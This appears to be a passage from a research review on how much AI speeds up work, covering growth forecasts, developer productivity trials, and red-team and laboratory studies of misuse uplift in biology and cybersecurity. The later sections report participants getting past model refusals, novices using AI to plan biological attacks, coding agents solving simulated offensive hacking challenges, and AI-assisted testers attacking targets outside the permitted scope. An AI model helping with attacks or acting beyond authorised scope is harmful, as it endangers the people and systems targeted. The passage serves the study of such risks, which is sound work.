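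The cutoff for excluding rare tasks affects the forecast more than either correction. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Including tasks that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the uncorrected forecast from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. They say in a footnote that they chose the cutoff because it reproduces the earlier 1.8, and that the earlier study's smaller sample had in effect imposed a similar cutoff. The two studies' agreement therefore doesn't independently support the 1.8 figure.

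### Chosen requests and whole groups of tasks

METR's main objection is that the speed-up and the share of wages cover different work. An O*NET task is really a group of tasks. One entry, for example, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements and other documents. Tamkin and McCrory measured the time saved on the documents that people chose to bring to Claude, then applied that saving to all the time workers spend on the group.

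A secretary might spend ten hours a week on documents, including two on memos that Claude can draft five times as fast. With Claude, the memos would take 24 minutes and the documents as a whole 8.4 hours. The speed-up for this group of tasks would be 1.19 instead of 5, and its logarithm 0.17 instead of 1.61. If every group were like this, the forecast would fall from 1.8% a year to 0.2%.

Selection makes the problem worse, as Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge, because people are more likely to turn to Claude when they expect it to help. The calculation also uses weights from how people worked before AI, which normally leads to an underestimate because workers can gain more by shifting towards work that AI has sped up. METR still expects the estimate to be too high on balance. It has not measured how much of each group Claude can speed up, so the size of the error is unknown. The revised figures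 from Appel and colleagues have the same error.

Some of the chosen requests are also for work that nobody would have paid for before, which Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks". For example, one of the two researchers began building small apps for personal use once AI could produce a working one on the first attempt. The measured speed-up is enormous because the work would previously have taken months, but he had never bothered to do it, which suggests that the apps are not worth much to him.

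### New products and faster research

Critics of Acemoglu's low estimate object that his formula counts only savings on work that people already do. His ceiling leaves out new products, faster research, and improvements to tasks that machines already perform, such as quality control. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

Research matters because its effect on growth lasts longer. Once every firm has adopted AI for its existing tasks, the savings stop growing and the economy returns to its earlier growth rate. Faster discovery raises the growth rate for as long as the speedup continues. American TFP grew by an average of 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024, according to figures that Tamkin and McCrory cite from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. If AI sped up research enough to raise that rate by a tenth, it would add 0.07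 percentage points a year, as much as Acemoglu's entire estimate.

Acemoglu did not expect large scientific advances from AI within ten years. He also argues that some new products, such as algorithms for manipulating people online, could add to GDP while making people worse off. This is a reason to separate growth from welfare, but it doesn't justify leaving new products out of a growth forecast. A better reason for caution, given by Aghion and Bunel, is that discoveries take time to use. AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

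### The estimates of 2026

Newer forecasts mostly lie between Acemoglu's figure and Anthropic's first. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimated the gains for 65 American industries separately, combined them in a model of the whole economy, and found that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth. Their earlier paper for the OECD, *Miracle or Myth?*, gave a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points. They also found that industries with small gains could hold back the rest by taking up a growing share of spending, but that this effect stays small if customers readily switch between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely.

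In the table below, the TFP figures for Appel and colleagues are their labour productivity figures multiplied by 0.6.

| Extra growth, points a year | TFP | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ceiling | 0.07 | |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Appel and colleagues, both corrections | 0.4–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | up to 0.9 | |

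Other economists let the share of work that AI affects grow over time instead of fixing it. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen by 2030 if AI took over cognitive work at different speeds. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. These scenarios illustrate what would follow from different paths of AI progress, but the model cannot show which path is likely.

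Moll and Imas (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. This figure is for total growth, so it can't go in the table, but it implies a much larger contribution from AI than Acemoglu's formula does.

Economic statistics do not yet settle how much AI has raised productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, notes that labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026,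 but total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. By contrast, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, use a method that separates innovation from the rest of production and find that AI is already having a material effect on official productivity figures, to which software and software research contribute heavily.

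One year of weak TFP growth is poor evidence against even the highest estimate in the table, because Tamkin and McCrory assume that AI takes ten years to spread through the economy. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

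## What have trials with software developers measured?

The growth forecasts rely on speed-ups from small experiments or from requests that people chose to bring to Claude. Software development allows a more direct check. Developers divide their work into separate tasks and record every change to the code, so researchers can time the tasks or count the changes.

### METR's first trial, early 2025

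In the trial by Becker and colleagues, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, an uplift factor of 0.84. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and each had about five years' experience with their own project. METR paid them $150 an hour. The tasks were real bug fixes and new features that took two hours on average. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

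The developers did not notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. That belief corresponds to an uplift factor of 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured factor. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they forecast the length of each task fairly well (the correlation with actual times was about 0.6).

The actual times were also self-reported, but developers logged them task by task and did not have to imagine how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Other measures of time showed a similar slowdown.

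Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found support for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
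- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over the years.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing. The trial was too small to show how much each cause contributed.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Inexperience with the tools may therefore not explain the slowdown, though much longer practice might still have helped.

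The result also depends on measuring time rather than lines of code. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work. The tasks took 19% longer, so developers still wrote about a quarter more lines per hour actually worked, and a study that counted lines would have reported a gain. Some of the extra code may have been useful, as developers gave mixed answers about whether AI had led them to do more than the task required.

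Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from experienced developers in mature projects, and say their result is consistent with large gains in small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models in the study are also old now, so a multiplier of 0.84 would be a poor choice for a forecast about current tools.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began another trial in August 2025. By then many developers were switching to agents, programs such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out a whole coding task with little supervision. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers' tasks took 18% less time (the uplift factor of 1.22 given earlier). The new developers' tasks took 4% less time (an uplift factor of 1.04),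 with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR calls these data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect, mainly because the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI mattered most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

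This selection effect can hide a large gain. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, of which eight take two hours with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect, even though AI cuts the time for all ten from 56 hours to 20, a 2.8-fold speed-up. The value uplift would be less than 2.8-fold if the developer would have considered the two long tasks not worth doing by hand.

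Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A developer who runs two one-hour tasks side by side and logs an hour for each records two hours of work but spends only one.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers. It says that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that the missing developers may include the most active users of AI.

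The average may also hide differences between developers. TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data in a blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and found an average time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the work was missing from the trial and that the missing work resembled the most favourable part of the data. This raised the overall saving to 20%, an uplift factor of 1.25.

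TFD offers the 20% as a rough illustration, using values chosen to favour a large effect. Half is probably too high an assumption for the share of tasks missing, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks held back. But the missing tasks may differ from anything in the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, while the developer who gained most saved 25%.

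### Why earlier trials found larger gains

In 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to each write a simple web server, and randomly chose which of them could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a time saving of 55.8%. This is an uplift factor of 2.3, although the paper also describes the result as a "55.8% increase in productivity", which would be a factor of 1.56. The confidence interval for the time saving runs from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to uplift factors from 1.3 to 9.

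The task suited the AI tool because the programmers had almost no existing code to understand and were done once their work passed automatic tests they could see in advance. As Becker and colleagues point out, the AI had also probably seen many similar programs in its training data. The programmers earned more for finishing faster, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

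*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied software developers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a project. Across 4,867 developers, those who took up Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

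The results for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The estimated effect in that experiment was a fall of 39%, with a very wide margin of error, and including its data would lower the overall gain to 21%.

The 26% also applies only to developers who took up the tool because their company offered it, not to everyone with access. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and 42.5% had done so after two reminders sent months later.

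Differences in design can explain why METR's first trial had a lower result than the earlier studies. Peng and colleagues chose a small, self-contained task, whereas METR's developers worked in large projects that they already knew well. Experience matters too, since less experienced programmers gained more in both earlier studies and most of METR's developers had been programming for over a decade. The tools cannot explain the lower result, because METR's developers had newer and better ones.

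Cui and colleagues counted weekly pull requests. This count rises if developers finish the same work faster, but also if they split it into smaller pieces or spend more of the week on coding. METR timed tasks fixed in advance to rule out those other explanations. However, its timing leaves out extra work that people take on because AI has made it easier, which a weekly count includes.

Peng, Cui and their colleagues include employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes METR's trial as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers. The companies' involvement is a reason for care, but the differences in trial design alone could produce the gap. The average of the three uplift factors, about 1.45, does not describe any of the three groups.

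### Coding agents in 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which write and run code from typed instructions. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed engineers who used either tool in the second week of January. They relied on the output of colleagues who never used the agents to estimate what the adopters would have produced without them. By the end of April, the adopters had merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

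The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the drop could be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study of Cursor that Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite found a gain that disappeared within about three months.

The engineers already had other AI tools, including an earlier form of Copilot, so the uplift factor of 1.24 compares agents with older AI tools rather than with no AI. Multiplying it by the 1.26 from Cui and colleagues gives 1.56, which is not a reliable estimate of the total uplift because the two groups of developers differ and agents may replace some of the help that the older tools gave.

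The engineers also chose whether to adopt the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by running it as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero. This makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead. But the test cannot rule out that they had more coding work from January onwards, which may be why they tried an agent.

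Cui and colleagues also compared adopters with non-adopters without relying on random assignment. This lowered the estimated gain at Microsoft from 27% to 8% and raised it at Accenture from 18% to 53%. The randomised estimates are noisy, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an estimate from a voluntary rollout could be too high or too low.

In the Microsoft study, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because someone on holiday neither uses an agent nor merges code, and agents may suit the work of some weeks better than others. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the pattern an association rather than an effect.

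Merged code can also increase more than finished software does. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that slower code review held back the gains from agents.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of coding agents with researchers instead of professional developers. The company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over six months, these researchers began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

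Access changed the researchers' habits only moderately. Of those given access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The 14% is the effect of offering access, so the effect on those who changed how they worked may be larger. In the same trial, researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more than those who had not, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

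The table converts the results for developers into uplift factors with 95% intervals:

| Study | Tools | Measure | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | Time on one set task | 2.3 (1.3–9) |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–23 | Pull requests a week | 1.26 (1.06–1.46) |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Time on own tasks | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | Time on own tasks | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
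| METR, new developers | Late 2025 | Time on own tasks | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early 2026 | Merged pull requests, compared with older AI | 1.24 (1.15–1.34) |

### What developers report

Developers' own estimates are higher. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

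The answers about speed and value can both be right. In an example from METR, a programmer spends four hours a day on documents, which take one hour each, and four hours on code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, so the programmer's daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. Doing the new day's work without AI would take 24 hours instead of eight, so the speed-up is 3. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × code changes, so that each is worth less without the other, the value rises from 1.8 to 4, an uplift factor of 2.2.

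The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.7. METR shows that value uplift generally lies between the speed-up on the old mix of tasks and the speed-up on the new mix, if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. Respondents who think of their current tasks will therefore tend to give numbers that are too high for forecasting total output.

The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts. Two questions about value should have produced matching answers but did not. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

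METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They knew that developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. AI may also be less useful for their work. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that their estimates were more realistic.

*Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 developers at a single company. They were highly satisfied with assistants such as GitHub Copilot but reported relatively small time savings.

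Self-reported speed-ups can be lower than other estimates. METR had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up for a few days, and all of their estimates were lower than the model's.

METR regards the transcript figures as a rough upper bound on the real gain. For one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand was for work they would not have done without AI. The person with the highest speed-up ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR therefore suggests that a trial where developers complete tasks one at a time may miss gains from running agents in parallel.

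### How far to discount a self-report

METR knows of only one field experiment that compared self-reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure, which is its own first trial. The developers' uplift factor was too high by a factor of 1.5. Put differently, they were wrong by 39 percentage points of task time, from 20% less to 19% more. These two descriptions fit the trial equally well but give different corrections for larger gains:

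| Reported uplift factor | Divided by 1.5 | With 39 points of time added back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (speed) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 (value, highest median) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (value, lowest median) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single trial cannot show which correction is better, or whether either applies to value, since the trial measured only time.

By contrast, programmers in the laboratory study by Peng and colleagues underestimated the gain. Those with Copilot estimated it at 35% on average, which is an uplift factor of 1.35 if they meant speed and 1.54 if they meant time saved. The measured factor was 2.3. The control group had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, yet its average guess was also 35%. This suggests that people partly report what they expect from AI in general. Those expectations may have been too low in 2022 and too high in early 2025.

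The METR survey allows a rough comparison for 2025. Respondents looking back to March of that year estimated their value uplift at 1.3. Developers in the first trial believed their speed uplift was 1.25, but METR's timing showed it was 0.84. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but the similar estimates suggest that the overestimate was not limited to the trial's 16 developers.

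The error may have shrunk since then. Agents can now complete some projects that would take a person days or weeks, and a saving that large is hard to mistake for a slowdown. Users have also had more practice, and those in the survey had used agents for an average of seven months.

But other changes make self-reports harder to trust. Someone who last worked without AI a year ago has little recent experience to compare with. Running several agents at once makes it harder to judge how long each task took, and people now take on work they would never have done by hand. Positively framed questions can also make a harmful effect look like no effect, according to *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies on coding assistants.

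A forecaster should therefore not apply one fixed discount to every self-report. The reported 3 is best treated as a speed-up on chosen tasks, not as a multiplier on a developer's whole output. For experienced developers using the tools of early 2026, a reasonable range for value uplift is about 1.1 to 2. The lower end allows for the small effects in METR's second trial, which were probably underestimates, and the upper end is the highest median self-report of value uplift, with no discount applied. This range is a judgement, not a measured interval, and it may be too low for the more capable agents released since.

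## What have red-team and laboratory uplift studies measured?

Researchers can time software developers at their real work, but they can't run a trial of a real attack, so studies of misuse measure a substitute. In biology, participants have answered test questions, written plans for experts to grade, or done harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Laboratory work is the closest of these to "laboratory success" in Righetti's formula, but it is by far the hardest to study. The largest trial of this kind took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR by Righetti, who helped run the trial.

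### Answers to test questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard problems from eight biology tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. With AI, participants could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Without it, they had ordinary internet search with the AI features switched off. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

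Zhang and colleagues write that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this number is almost certainly an odds ratio. They label the interval around it, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds ratio, and their accuracy figures fit that reading. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The odds rise from 0.053 to at least 0.205, a ratio of 3.9, which becomes 4.16 if accuracy with AI was 18%. At a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 means an uplift factor of about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. For people who answer 30% of the questions correctly without AI, it would mean an uplift factor of only 2.1.

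Results also varied between tests. These are average scores on four of them, with those of experts who had no AI where Zhang and colleagues give them:

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Uplift factor | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | |
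| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | |

In the first two tests, participants got credit only if they picked out every correct statement from a list. This keeps scores without AI very low, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. Partial credit would probably have lowered the ratio, even with no change in what participants knew. On the long virology problem, everyone received the key research paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the information.

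Six of the eight tests relied on the same ten people, with only one or two answering each question. These ten alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so the questions they answered with AI were not randomly assigned. The other 47 participants mostly did one coding task each.

AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a test of practical research skills, novices with AI scored 42% and the best model alone scored 60%, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. An uplift factor from a study like this therefore depends on both how much the AI knows and how well people use it.

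### Written plans

In a red-team exercise, people play the part of attackers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes one in which 36 people, from novices to experts, planned a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model received slightly lower grades than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other received slightly higher grades, but the grades did not differ significantly. Participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

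OpenAI ran a similar study in the same year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave them a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now out of date because their models are several generations old.

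Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. Novices with Claude Opus 4 (2025) scored 2.53 times as high on their plans as people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and that Anthropic's results contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In a later trial, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists, average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a ratio of 1.7. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

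Differences in baseline scores help explain why the ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.7 while the models improved. A score cannot exceed 1, so a group that scores 0.37 without AI can improve at most 2.7-fold. Experts start with higher scores than novices, so they have less room to improve. The tasks and marking schemes also differed, so these ratios cannot show whether newer models help people more or less.

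Using any of them as an uplift factor for attacks would be a worse mistake, because a plan's score is not its probability of success. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must be right, and its score is the share that are. If errors fall at random, raising the score from 0.37 to 0.64, a ratio of 1.7, raises the chance that the whole plan is right from 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 87, a 240-fold increase. But if one essential step is beyond both groups, neither plan can work, and AI adds nothing to the chance of success even though the scores rise by the same ratio.

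Plan scores are still useful evidence of whether AI helps or hinders, since a plan with fewer errors is more likely to work. They also help to rule out risk, because people who make fatal mistakes on paper even with AI would probably fail in practice too. But a good score doesn't show whether the person who wrote the plan could do the physical work it requires.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff gave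 them goals but no instructions.

The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other group's devices and network blocked AI, including AI summaries in search engines. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The uplift factor is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

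Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, published the success rates for each task. The uplift factors below use whole numbers of participants, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded percentages:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
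| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 62%). This comparison is a little weaker because it excludes people who dropped out after the groups had formed, and AI may have influenced who stayed.

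The trial also shows how multiplying success rates can mislead a forecaster. Active Site explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. But multiplying the rates in the table gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without it, far below the actual 5.2% and 6.6%, and an uplift factor of 1.6 instead of 0.79. Multiplying works only if each later rate is measured among the people who passed the earlier tasks. In this trial, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, and people who did well at one task probably tended to do well at others.

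Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model gives an uplift factor of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For completing the core tasks, it gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This second figure is better for forecasts about people who must complete all the core tasks, although a real project would involve work that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

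People with AI also got further on tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. (In Active Site's summary, the count is 16 of 17 steps.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward.

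### What the trial could have missed

The trial was too small to reliably detect a near doubling of the low success rate it found. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters also expected a large gain. With the actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise to about 12%.

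The same data are more informative about percentage-point uplift. A standard calculation from the nine successes gives an interval of about −10 to +7 points. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling from a low baseline, but fairly good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not add the 10 points in Righetti's main scenario.

The result might also have been different if participants had used the AI better. They had four hours of training and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to examine. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

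Righetti points out that a trial of this kind measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The true factor would be higher if AI helps most with the parts that the trial left out, and lower if those parts depend mainly on money and access.

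The LLMs' advice was often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose components and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the right ones. But many had requested several alternatives, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

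If all 60 had started with a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, and the uplift factor would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. But they also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so better advice could raise the factor even if AI doesn't improve people's hand skills.

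Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tried to measure hands-on skill. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Some had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The results favoured the group with AI but were not statistically significant. With ten people, even a difference between success rates of 80% and 40% could be due to chance, so the pilot shows mainly that such a study is feasible.

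### Cybersecurity

Hacking takes place at a computer, so a trial can have participants attempt a complete attack on a simulated target. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, conducted for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attacks of increasing difficulty, half of them with access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

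On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. The estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. When both rates are that close to zero, one extra success can change their ratio enormously, so there is no meaningful uplift factor for these attacks.

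Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally throughout. Refusals also slowed participants down, and half of those with AI had at least one request refused. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

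Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These ratios are not statistically significant either. Selection may also make the speed-up look too small, because the ratios compare only people who finished, and AI may have enabled some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up.

Aguirre and colleagues' results were already out of date when they published them in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available that April. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a program hung. Anyone who could install an agent could now carry out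 attacks that nearly everyone using a chatbot had failed to complete.

The simulated systems had known weaknesses and no defenders, so novices might still fail against real companies, where AI may also help the defenders. But the result shows that measured uplift can grow from small to very large within a year when AI goes from advising a person to doing the work.

A more recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a more realistic task. Its 40 participants did penetration testing, in which a client authorises someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The researchers paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network and could choose their own targets. The AI group used Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

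Participants with AI found more genuine weaknesses on more machines, and more of them obtained results on the internal network, but the highest individual score came from someone without AI. Participants with AI also attacked targets outside the permitted area much more often. Attacking those targets reduces the value of a professional's work, but criminals aren't bound by such limits, so the right uplift factor depends on whose work the forecast is about.

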